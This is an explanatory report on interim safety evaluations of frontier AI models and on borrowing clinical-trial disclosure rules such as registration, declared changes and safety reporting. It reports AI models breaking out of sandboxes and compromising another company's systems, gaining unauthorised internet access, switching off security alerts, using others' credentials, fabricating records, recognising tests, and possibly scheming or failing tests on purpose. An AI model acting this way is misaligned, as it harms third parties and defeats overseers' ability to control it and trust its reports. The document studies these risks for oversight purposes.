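# Disclosing interim safety evaluations of AI models, and deciding when to halt or proceed

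## Evaluations during training and before release

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour before releasing them to the public. They now run many of the same tests earlier, on models that are still in training or that only their own staff can use. An interim safety evaluation is a test of this kind, run before the developer has made a final decision on whether to continue training the model or to release it. A bad result may lead the developer to add protections or to halt, but a halt may apply only to the release, while training and staff use continue.

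Before it has any results, a developer can fix which tests it will run, how it will score them and what result will stop the work. During the work, it has to decide whom to tell about results that may still change. At the end, it publishes an account of what it tested and found. Handling one of these stages well does not settle the others. For example, readers of even a thorough release report cannot tell whether the developer kept to its original pass mark unless someone recorded that mark beforehand. Medicine has dealt with similar problems for decades, because researchers in clinical trials often look at patients' results before the trial ends.

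### From pretraining to public release

Developers first pretrain a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Many of these tasks involve writing and running programs, so a model can affect real computers well before its training is complete. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which testers can examine while the run continues.

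At some point the developer lets its own staff and systems use the model, a stage called internal deployment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on giving outside assessors access inside AI companies, defines internal use to include writing code, running experiments, and training, evaluating and monitoring other models. According to a news report by IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has acknowledged that risk rises once employees can connect a model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

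Public release is the last stage, and it does not always happen. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, which its developer, Anthropic, gave to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April 2026. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself.

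A developer must decide at least four times whether to proceed, when starting training, continuing it, allowing internal use and releasing the model. The model does not exist before training starts, so the evidence for the first decision has to come from its predecessors and from tests of the computing environment that will contain it. The decision to continue training recurs, and formal requirements for it are recent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, or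 from staff use to the public.

Some developers leave the timing much looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the published safety rules of twelve companies, gave one company zero for evaluation frequency. That company wrote that it would typically repeat tests as a model "nears or completes training", but it did not tie them to growth in training compute or to fixed time intervals.

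### What developers test

Dangerous capability evaluations measure what harm a model could do if someone misused it or it acted on its own. The usual concerns are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release in the summer of 2026, got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The score was hard to interpret because Astra's training data might have included the same vulnerabilities. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra again did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser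 and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. OpenAI based its conclusion about the model on all of this evidence.

Alignment evaluations measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends and stays within its limits when it could exceed them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists failures the company looks for: bypassing an explicit refusal of permission, hiding from the user that a task could not be completed, exceeding permissions, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other AI agents. Some of these tests are fixed sets of tasks that OpenAI repeats from model to model. During reinforcement learning, the company also tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour across training steps, and uses the trend in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

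OpenAI tested Astra by adding honeypots (tempting targets outside the assigned task) to the hardest problems of a cybersecurity test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of the tests, while OpenAI recorded no such attempt by Astra. But OpenAI modelled the test on a failure it already knew about, so a score of zero is weak evidence about failures nobody has imagined. To find such failures, the company uses auditor agents (AI systems with a large computing budget) to alter tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricating lost records without telling the user.

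Safeguard evaluations test the protections around a model: its trained refusals, the filters that screen requests, the monitors that watch its actions, and the isolated environments, called sandboxes, in which it runs. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Because some requests still get past Astra's refusals, OpenAI adds further layers of protection. To test its sandboxes, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside them.

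The balance among these tests shifts as a model moves towards release, roughly as follows.

| Decision | What exists to test | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | Earlier models and the planned training environment | Expected capabilities; strength of the sandbox |
| Continue training | A series of checkpoints | Capabilities nearing a danger level; signs of misalignment; containment |
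| Allow internal use | A late checkpoint or finished model, sometimes without refusals | Behaviour with real tools and permissions; monitoring; control of staff access |
| Release | The final model with its public safeguards | Full capabilities; alignment in ordinary use; resistance to misuse |

### Why a checkpoint can score differently from the finished model

Interim results can become outdated, most obviously because training continues. A checkpoint that fails a task in the middle of a run may be followed by one that succeeds a few weeks later, so a developer that waits for a dangerous score before acting leaves no margin for capability gains between tests. A lower warning threshold can trigger action earlier. Alignment may also improve or deteriorate over the same weeks. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to collect high rewards without doing what its developers intended, while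 other parts of training aim to remove that habit.

A low score may also reflect weak elicitation, which means that testers did too little, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning or computing time, to bring out what the model can do. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but when a model fails, the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. A low score from a hurried test of an early checkpoint therefore offers little reassurance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found a commitment to full elicitation in seven of the twelve company policies it compared.

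Missing safeguards, by contrast, can make a checkpoint look more dangerous than the product. Developers often leave safeguards out deliberately, keeping "helpful-only" versions without the usual safety restrictions to measure raw ability. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used such a version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols. OpenAI likewise states that Astra's results on its newer exploit benchmark reflect a level of access meant for defensive security work, not the model's default configuration. Readers who see only a score cannot tell whether it describes the model that staff are using, the one the public will get, or neither.

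Another difficulty is that models sometimes recognise a test. In an OpenAI study, models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about what an evaluator is looking for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the reverse, with models behaving better when they recognise a test and getting flattering alignment scores as a result. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in use, so the scores had some value for comparing models, but they are a less reliable guide to how often any one model will misbehave.

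Interim tests may be better than final ones at detecting at least one kind of failure: scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it hides its actions competently and testers also cannot read its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might lack one of those properties, so testers could catch scheming that they would miss in the final model. The post concedes that scheming might emerge in a form undetectable at every point of training, in which case examining more checkpoints would not help. But testing only the final model assumes that it will still show any problem that earlier checkpoints would have revealed, and nobody has established that.

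### Thresholds and documents

Most large developers have published a safety framework, which describes how the company will evaluate its models for severe risks and respond to the results. METR counted twelve by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

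OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds that show why the timing of tests matters. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, regardless of plans for release. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and it can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A company that tested only finished models could not apply the Critical rule in time, because development would already be over.

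The rule took effect in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and confirmed the finding on 1 September, after more testing. In between, it tightened security and delayed parts of the model's development based on preliminary evidence.

Most of what outsiders learn comes from system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a model at its launch and reports the tests and safeguards behind the release. A risk report describes the remaining dangers from the models a developer is using or offering, and argues that the safeguards are adequate. It doesn't have to be tied to a launch, and Delaney and colleagues recommend one whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to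 March 2026)* (2026), an early example by an outside organisation, covers the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month.

### Risks that arise before release

The interval between a model's first internal use and its launch can be long. GPT-4 spent about six months inside OpenAI before launch. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Delaney and colleagues think the interval has generally shortened, though its exact length is often unknown. A shorter interval reduces exposure inside the company but leaves less time for testing.

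In the meantime, the developer's most capable model may have access to the company's training infrastructure, its security controls and other systems' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Delaney and colleagues name three main harms that could follow: sabotage of the company's own AI research, catastrophic misuse by an insider, and unauthorised copying of the weights by a person or a model. None of them requires a public launch. Once someone else has a copy of the weights, the developer cannot recall it, and a system card published a month later would come too late to prevent the loss.

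In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in network settings and gained limited access to the internet, IT之家 reported. During ordinary work, an OpenAI agent switched off security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages applied to them. California has since sued the company, and in the newly filed case its attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

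The July break-in complicates the case for earlier testing because the harm came from a test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full cyber abilities, which is good elicitation but made the sandbox especially important. Testing earlier brings some of the danger earlier too, but it gives the developer a chance to act before staff rely on a model and before customers have it. If the results are reported only at release, everyone else learns of them after the company has taken part of the risk, in this case with another company's systems.

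### Who the results are for

The first reviewers are internal. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. These people can stop a training run, but they work for or govern the organisation that wants the model finished.

Outside evaluators have little or none of that conflict, but they have usually lacked access, though this has begun to change. In November 2026, OpenAI named four organisations whose assessors can receive model checkpoints, training data and records from monitoring systems, according to ITPro. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that every frontier company take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would have nearly as much access as employees and would examine training processes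 as well as finished models.

Governments may need to know early so they can prepare defences or require changes before a company releases a model. When OpenAI decided in August to delay Astra, it voluntarily told the US administration, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Investors have a different interest, since a halt can postpone the income from a new model. Anthropic was preparing a public share offering when Amodei made his proposal, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

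The public is usually the last to learn about evaluation results, partly for security reasons. A detailed account of how a company guards against its own staff would be useful to a malicious employee, so Delaney and colleagues would send that part of a risk report to regulators in a confidential annex. They consider the evidence about a model's misbehaviour more suitable for a public summary.

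## What clinical trials disclose, and how far the comparison with AI holds

A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers, usually by giving it to some of them, chosen at random, and giving the others a standard treatment or a placebo (an inactive copy). The sponsor, the organisation that starts and controls the trial, is often the company that hopes to sell the treatment. Regulators, journals and researchers have responded to that conflict of interest with a series of disclosures that begins before the first volunteer enrols and continues after the last one finishes.

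Like drug trial sponsors, AI developers test what they hope to sell, and several writers have urged them to borrow from medicine. Some of the medical rules would need little change, but others depend on things that AI evaluations usually lack, such as a comparison group. Sponsors also often break the rules, and how they do so matters to anyone thinking of adopting those rules for AI.

### From registration to the journal report

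A sponsor first enters the trial in a public register, such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States. The entry lists the trial's outcomes, which are the measurements used to judge the treatment. One or more are marked as primary, meaning that the judgment will depend mainly on them. The register dates each version and keeps the old ones, so readers can see whether a sponsor replaced an outcome during the trial. Since 2005, leading medical journals have made registration before enrolment a condition of publication.

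The full plan is in the trial's protocol. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that every protocol should contain, including narrowly defined outcomes. For a blood pressure drug, investigators should specify whether they will measure systolic pressure, whether they will use the final reading or the change since the start, how they will combine the patients' readings, and when the outcome will be measured. An investigator who had promised only to measure "blood pressure" could calculate the result in several ways and publish the most favorable one.

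Another item concerns interim analyses, which are done while the trial is still running. The protocol should describe any guidelines for stopping early and name who will see the interim results and who makes the final decision to end the trial. An ethics committee has to approve the protocol before anyone enrols. Investigators may amend it later, but each version should record what changed and when. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a protocol could cover every item in full and still describe a badly designed trial.

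Trial sponsors must report some safety information before the trial ends. In the US, eCFR's *IND safety reporting* sets out the rule for investigational new drugs, which researchers may test on people but companies generally cannot yet sell. The sponsor must report a reaction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, if it is serious and unexpected and there is evidence that the drug caused it. Serious reactions include death, hospital admission and lasting disability. A reaction is unexpected if the investigator brochure, where the sponsor describes the drug's known risks, does not list it or lists only something milder or less specific. For example, if the brochure mentions only hepatitis and a patient's liver tissue dies, the reaction is unexpected.

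The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report such a reaction to the FDA and to every investigator using the drug. If an unexpected reaction kills a patient or puts one at immediate risk of death, the sponsor has seven days to notify the FDA. The seven days run from when the sponsor first receives the information, but the 15 days run from when it determines that the event qualifies, so a sponsor that takes longer to decide has more time to report. The 15-day duty also covers worrying results from animal experiments, laboratory tests and other people's studies, and an important rise in the rate of a known reaction. Filing a report does not count as admitting that the drug caused the harm. The rule does not require the sponsor to tell the public.

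The public results come later. For trials that US law covers, sponsors must post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the primary completion date, when investigators take the last measurement of the primary outcome. According to Relias Media's *Highlights from Final Rule on Clinical Trial Results Submissions*, they must submit the results for primary and secondary outcomes, the full protocol, the statistical analysis plan and three tables of harms, which cover serious events, other events that affected at least 5% of any group, and deaths from all causes. But the National Library of Medicine says a sponsor can delay if the FDA has not yet approved the product for any use and the sponsor intends to keep developing it. The public may therefore wait longest for results on products that are not yet on sale.

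Most doctors read about a trial in a journal, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that a journal report should contain. Authors should explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines, and say why the trial ended if it stopped early. Like SPIRIT, CONSORT allows investigators to change their plans after the trial begins, but they should disclose important changes, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses, and give their reasons.

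### The vaccine protocols of 2020

Companies have usually kept full protocols confidential while a trial is running. But the makers of the leading Covid-19 vaccines published theirs in September 2020, Moderna and Pfizer on the 17th and AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson within a week after that. Many people feared that the US government would rush a vaccine through before the presidential election in November, and the companies wanted to show that they had settled their criteria in advance. Each protocol gave the number of Covid-19 cases at which the company would examine the data and how well the vaccine would have to perform.

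Outside scientists could now criticise the trials before anyone knew the results. In October, Peter Doshi, an editor at the *BMJ*, objected that the trials were not designed to show whether the vaccines prevented hospital admissions or deaths. He did not yet know whether the vaccines worked, so nobody could accuse him of changing his criteria in response to the results.

Publishing the protocols also let outsiders see when a company changed its plan. Pfizer's protocol called for a first look at the data after 32 cases. In November, the company announced that it had dropped that look after talking to the FDA, and it reported its first results from 94 cases. The change was probably harmless, because waiting for more cases gives a more reliable estimate. Outsiders could still ask why the plan had changed because they had the original, which revealed nothing about the trial's results. An AI developer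 could do the same by publishing its tests and thresholds before training, even if it needs to keep interim scores confidential.

### How often sponsors follow the rules

Sponsors often miss the legal deadline for reporting trial results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole register and used its data to work out which trials the law covered and when their results were due. Sponsors had submitted results for 63.8% of the 4,209 trials due by September 2019, and had done so on time for 40.9%. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018. The researchers excluded trials when the registry data left doubt about whether they were due, so they probably did not exaggerate the number of breaches. They did not check whether sponsors had published missing results elsewhere.

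The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 per trial for each day of delay in reporting results. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement would have brought in over $4 billion, but they could not find any fines. The agency told them it preferred voluntary compliance. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it issued its first public notice of noncompliance only in 2021 and has taken little public action since.

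On 30 March 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results from over 3,000 trials, again asking for voluntary compliance. Its analysis found results missing for 29.6% of the trials it examined, according to the law firm King & Spalding. That is lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, but the FDA did not disclose what period it had examined, so it is unclear whether reporting has improved.

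FDA commissioner Marty Makary said that companies too often suppress unfavourable results, MedTech Intelligence reported. In the 2019 data, however, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that non-commercial sponsors outside the US government had. Government agencies did worst, with 31.4% on time. Experience made a bigger difference, as the sponsors with the most registered trials had nearly 12 times the odds of the smallest ones. Profit is therefore a poor explanation for most missed deadlines. Many sponsors probably lack the staff or the habit of reporting, and they know that the FDA is unlikely to punish them.

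Registration is also incomplete. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials at seven universities and found that 64% had been registered in advance. For the other 36%, readers cannot use the register to check what the investigators originally intended.

Even when investigators report a trial on time, they may not report the outcomes they planned. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each trial's published outcomes with those in its pre-trial protocol or, if they could not find one, with those in its register entry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's authors had declared the change.

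These trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new, an average of more than five per trial. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, which forbids this. When Goldacre and colleagues sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, and the *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

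The researchers did not assess whether the switches had misled doctors, and some may have been innocent. But an earlier review they cite found that switching favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials checked for this. A reader who sees only the chosen outcomes will tend to think a treatment works better than it does.

Trial reports probably become somewhat more complete when journals endorse a reporting checklist. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials, in which reports in journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist were more complete on 25 of 27 items. They add that this cannot prove cause and effect, since better journals may be more likely to endorse it.

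### The CLASS trial

Sponsors can also mislead readers by choosing which period to report. The CLASS study tested celecoxib, a painkiller that its maker hoped would cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs such as ibuprofen. In September 2000, *JAMA* published results from the first six months, which showed fewer ulcers and ulcer complications among patients taking celecoxib. The paper combined two trials that had both run longer than six months, and the investigators already had the later data.

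The longer results became public because the company had to give them to the FDA, which released them in early 2001. Peter Jüni, Anne Rutjes and Paul Dieppe pointed out in the *BMJ* in 2002 that almost all the ulcer complications in the second half of the trials had occurred in patients taking celecoxib. Over the whole period, the drug's advantage in preventing complications had largely disappeared.

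The investigators replied that so many patients had dropped out after six months that the later comparison was unreliable. That is a real statistical problem, but they could have published both analyses and explained why they preferred the shorter one. *JAMA*'s readers did not know that there were two analyses to choose between.

Some sponsors have withheld entire trials. In 2004, GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children (Sim and Detmer, 2005, *Beyond Trial Registration*). Without a register, outsiders may not know that such a trial took place.

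### What AI developers have in common with sponsors

An AI developer has plenty of reason to prefer a reassuring result, and it usually chooses the tests, runs them and writes the report. Rules fixed in advance help even honest developers, who can otherwise talk themselves into a convenient choice. The CLASS investigators had a respectable reason for cutting off their data at six months, and that choice also suited their sponsor.

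Developers also look at their results repeatedly, as trial investigators do in interim analyses, and each look is another chance to be misled by luck. In a trial, the usual worry is that an early run of good results makes a drug seem better than it is. An AI developer might rerun a test until the model passes, or test ten checkpoints and stop at the one with the lowest score. Trial statisticians have methods to adjust for repeated looks, but these methods work only if the looks are recorded.

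AI evaluations most resemble clinical trials in how much freedom they leave to choose what to report. A developer can choose among benchmarks, checkpoints, prompts, numbers of attempts and ways of scoring, so it has at least as much freedom as a trial investigator. Developers often have good reason to change a test midway. OpenAI, for example, added a second cyber benchmark for Astra after doubting the first, and reported both. Under CONSORT, a trial investigator could do the same by labelling the second test as unplanned and explaining why it was necessary. If a developer also does this, readers can distinguish an attempt to fix a flawed test from an attempt to find an easier one.

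The evidence on compliance should also apply to AI. DeVito and colleagues found that large, experienced sponsors were much more likely to report on time. Frontier AI companies are few and very well funded, so a lack of staff would not excuse late reporting. But the five journals in *COMPare* were also well funded, and they tolerated breaches of a standard they had publicly endorsed, which suggests that a developer's promise to follow a reporting standard means little unless someone checks.

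### Where the comparison fails

#### Most AI evaluations have no control group

A randomised trial can show that a drug caused an effect because chance alone decided who received it. Most AI evaluations test one model by itself. This can show that the model is capable of a task, since one working cyberattack is enough to prove it can produce one, but not how much danger the model adds, because a person might have managed the same task with a search engine. To measure the added danger, developers sometimes run controlled trials comparing people who have the model with people who don't. These studies could follow CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials, with almost no changes.

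Otherwise, developers tend to compare a new model with its predecessor, as OpenAI did with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The equivalent in medicine is a historical control group, and the FDA's safety rule accepts a comparison with one as evidence that a drug may be causing harm. But comparing two models is fair only if the developer gave both the same tasks, tools and time.

It is also unclear whom the tests represent. Patients in a trial stand in for future patients, but testers who try to misuse a model stand in for future attackers, whose number and skill nobody knows. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, proposes treating this as a question of sample size. If testers make n independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, each with probability p of succeeding, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting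 this equal to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n. If 3,000 attempts all failed, one could therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would succeed.

The essay estimates that 3,000 attempts by groups with about $1 million each would cost $3 billion, roughly a hundred times its figure for a late-stage drug trial. Even with that many attempts, the calculation would understate the risk, because attackers' successes aren't independent of each other in the way patients' bad reactions are. Once one attacker posts a working prompt online, thousands of others can use it.

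#### The model changes between tests

A drug stays chemically the same throughout a trial, so each new patient makes the estimate of its effect more precise. A developer that runs 100 tasks on one checkpoint and 100 on the next has two small samples from two different models. It can look for a trend across them, but it cannot pool them as if it had run 200 tasks on one model. The statistical rules for interim analyses are designed for data that accumulate on an unchanging treatment, so AI developers would have to adapt them before using them.

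Models also keep changing after release. The physician's essay points out that drug makers have to run new studies when they modify a product or want to sell it to a different group of patients, while AI developers often generalise from old tests. For each result, a developer should at least state the exact checkpoint, the active safeguards and the tools the model could use.

#### The model may recognise the test

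People behave differently when they know they are being studied, and some feel better after taking a placebo. Investigators deal with this by blinding the trial, keeping patients, and often their doctors, from knowing who received the real treatment. Patients in both groups know they are in a trial, so the effect of that knowledge should be about the same in each group and cancel out when investigators compare them.

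If a model behaves well because it has detected signs of a test, its score partly measures its ability to detect tests. AI evaluators usually have no control group to cancel out this bias. A previous model is a poor control because a more capable model may be better at detecting tests. The bias also doesn't always make a model look better, since OpenAI's "metagaming" study found bias in the opposite direction. Developers can make tests more realistic and check the results against behaviour in ordinary use, but no one has found an equivalent of the placebo that would remove the problem.

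This limits what readers can learn about alignment from a trial-style report. A developer could register its plan, honestly report every outcome and declare every change, and still publish the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Capability results are less affected, because a model may deliberately fail a test but cannot fake a working attack.

#### Harm can reach people who never agreed to take part

Volunteers in a trial give informed consent, meaning they agree to accept the risks after someone explains them. Under SPIRIT, investigators should also describe any compensation for people harmed by the trial. This system is based on the assumption that the people at risk are mostly those who consented. According to the physician's essay, drugs in development have little or no history of harming anyone else. That slightly understates the harm medicine can do to others, since overuse of antibiotics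 breeds resistant bacteria that infect people who never took them, but trial rules were not designed for such cases.

Hugging Face, by contrast, had not agreed to take part in the evaluation that led to the July 2026 break-in. No consent form could have covered every company the models might have reached. An AI developer's nearest substitute for consent is an independent review of the sandbox before a dangerous test begins, and a duty afterwards to warn anyone affected. Trial sponsors send urgent safety reports to the investigators using the drug. An AI developer would need to notify more groups, including the victims, the companies that run the affected systems and other developers whose models might do the same thing.

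Another difference is that drug researchers test whether a drug is dangerous to the person who takes it, but hardly ever whether someone could deliberately use it as a weapon. A full table of side effects helps doctors and harms nobody, but a full account of how a model broke into a browser might help a criminal do it again. AI developers therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold some details that a drug company would have to publish. They can still disclose that they ran the test, what the threshold was, and whether the model crossed it.

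#### Most releases need nobody's approval

The FDA obtained the full CLASS data because a company needs the agency's permission to sell a medicine in the US, and the agency can ask for the evidence. Most AI developers can release a model without anyone's permission. The physician's essay also lists independent safety committees, ethics committees, auditors and public registers of studies, and notes that none is standard for high-risk AI. In medicine, one of these bodies may have seen what a journal article leaves out.

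### Should a regulator approve AI models?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts to argue for an AI regulator like the FDA. The institute, a British research organisation, compares foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models such as GPT-4) with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk category. It argues that the models are at least as complex as these devices, more novel, and potentially just as dangerous. It wants developers to prove that a model is safe before they sell it, with outside audits as part of the process.

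At present, an outsider who suspects that a model is dangerous has to find the evidence, usually without access to the model's training or internal tests. An approval system would instead require the developer to show that the model is safe, and a developer with weak evidence would have to wait. The FDA also agrees on test plans with companies in advance and can inspect their data. An AI regulator with similar powers would make selective reporting much harder, because it could ask for results that a developer had left out.

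The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that there are serious difficulties. Compliance is expensive and could entrench the largest companies. Especially when a technology is new, a regulator may depend on the industry for expertise and become too sympathetic to it. Perhaps most important, the FDA largely judges a device for a specific purpose, such as a pacemaker for keeping a heart beating. A regulator has no comparable question to ask about a general-purpose model, which can write poetry, debug software and answer questions about viruses.

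The physician's essay replies that developers should narrow the permitted uses until they can test them properly, just as drug companies may market a medicine only for the conditions and patients for which they have evidence. This would make sense for a model that advises doctors or screens job applicants. It would do less to prevent misuse, because attackers would ignore the restrictions. It would also remove much of what customers pay for.

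Speed is another objection. According to the essay, clinical testing takes about six to seven years for most drugs, and longer for cancer drugs. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year. An AI regulator would have to decide in weeks, using tests that are still much less settled than those for drugs. It might approve models on weak evidence, giving the public unjustified confidence, or hold back a model that people could use to find and repair security flaws.

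An approval system that covered only public release would also come too late for risks that arise while a model is still inside the developer. The FDA reviews a drug before it is first tested in people and again before it goes on sale. The closest equivalent in AI would be a review before a dangerous training run or before staff use the model, and the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that developers notify regulators before large training runs.

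*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a lighter approach, in which governments keep a register of frontier models without requiring licences or setting mandatory safety standards. Developers would enter each model before deployment, describe its evaluations and their results, and review the entry twice a year. Companies that failed to register would pay a percentage of their annual turnover, and other businesses could use only registered models. Restricting what businesses can use might work better than the FDA's unused fines, because customers would have their own reason to check that a model was registered.

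Despite its name, this register would serve a different purpose from ClinicalTrials.gov. McKernon and colleagues would have developers register a model before deployment, when most of the tests are already over. The government would learn what a developer found, but could not tell whether the developer had changed its tests or thresholds during testing. To check that, it would need developers to make their first entry before they had any results.

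On balance, the case for requiring regulatory approval is strongest for models that their developers already think may be near a severe danger threshold. For these, a regulator could focus on a few specific harms instead of certifying the model as safe for everything. For the much larger number of weaker models, the cost and the lack of good tests are strong arguments against requiring it. Developers can improve disclosure with or without an approval requirement by publishing a dated plan, as the vaccine makers published their full protocols.

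### Which rules to adopt

Trial rules about honesty regarding the plan transfer most easily to AI, because they do not depend on what is being tested. Rules about timing and who receives a report need changing. Rules that assume a fixed product with a defined use do not transfer at all.

| Trial rule | Fit | What an AI developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Register outcomes before the study starts | Direct | Publish a dated list of tests and thresholds before the first result, holding back hazardous details |
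| Declare changes, with reasons | Direct | Keep a public log of added, dropped and altered tests |
| Report all planned outcomes and harms | Direct | Report every planned test, including those that the model failed or nobody completed |
| Explain interim analyses and why the study stopped | Direct | Say which checkpoints it tested, what rule applied and what caused any halt |
| Report serious, unexpected reactions in 7 or 15 days | With changes | Write down expected misbehaviour in advance; start the clock when staff learn of an incident; warn affected outsiders |
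| Post results within a year | With changes | Report before or at release, and during long periods of internal use |
| Compare with a control group | With changes | Use one to measure help to people; otherwise test the previous model under the same conditions |
| Obtain consent from participants | With changes | Have outsiders review containment before a dangerous test |
| Pool data from successive looks | Poor | Analyse each checkpoint separately |
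| Approve a product for one defined use | Poor | Use it for specialised products, not for a general model's overall safety |

AI disclosure rules should not include the exception that lets clinical trial sponsors delay results for unapproved products. It would let developers withhold results for as long as a model was in internal use, when outsiders know least about it.

Someone will need to check compliance with any of these rules. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, argued for audit and individual accountability after the World Health Organization declared that all trials should publish their methods and results. He and his colleagues later set up a public website, updated daily, that names each overdue trial and its sponsor. In *COMPare*, checking a trial against its plan took one to seven hours. System cards can be much longer than journal articles, but there are only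 about a dozen frontier developers, so a small team could do the checking if the developers published their plans.

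## Writing and registering the evaluation plan before training

An outsider can check a system card against an evaluation plan only if the plan is so specific that two people applying it to the same results would reach the same verdict. Most published safety frameworks aren't that specific. METR compared twelve of them and noted that xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. A framework also has to cover every model a company builds while it is in force, so it can't specify the checkpoints or the test version for any one of them. An evaluation plan can specify these because it covers a single training run. The developer should finish the plan before training starts, because once the first checkpoint exists, someone in the company may already know how it scores.

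### What the plan contains

The plan begins with the risk and a threat model, which is an account of who could cause the harm and how. Testers can rarely try the dangerous task itself, so they use a safer proxy, such as breaking into a simulated network instead of a hospital's. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that failure at the proxy is reassuring only if any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. Experts on how attackers work may be able to defend that assumption for human misuse, but it is much harder to defend for a model acting on its own, which might find a route no person would take.

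Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify a list of such assumptions for outside experts to review, and they want regulators to stop development if the justification is inadequate. They think many of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, so a regulator who strictly followed their proposal would have to halt work on the riskiest models now. A developer that rejects this conclusion can still list its assumptions. If one of them proves false during training, readers will know which results depended on it.

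The developer then names the test set and its version, and states which tasks it has kept out of the training data. It should identify each checkpoint by the total computation used in training up to that point, since a promise to test "a late checkpoint" would leave the developer free to choose among several. It also has to state which safeguards will be on for each test.

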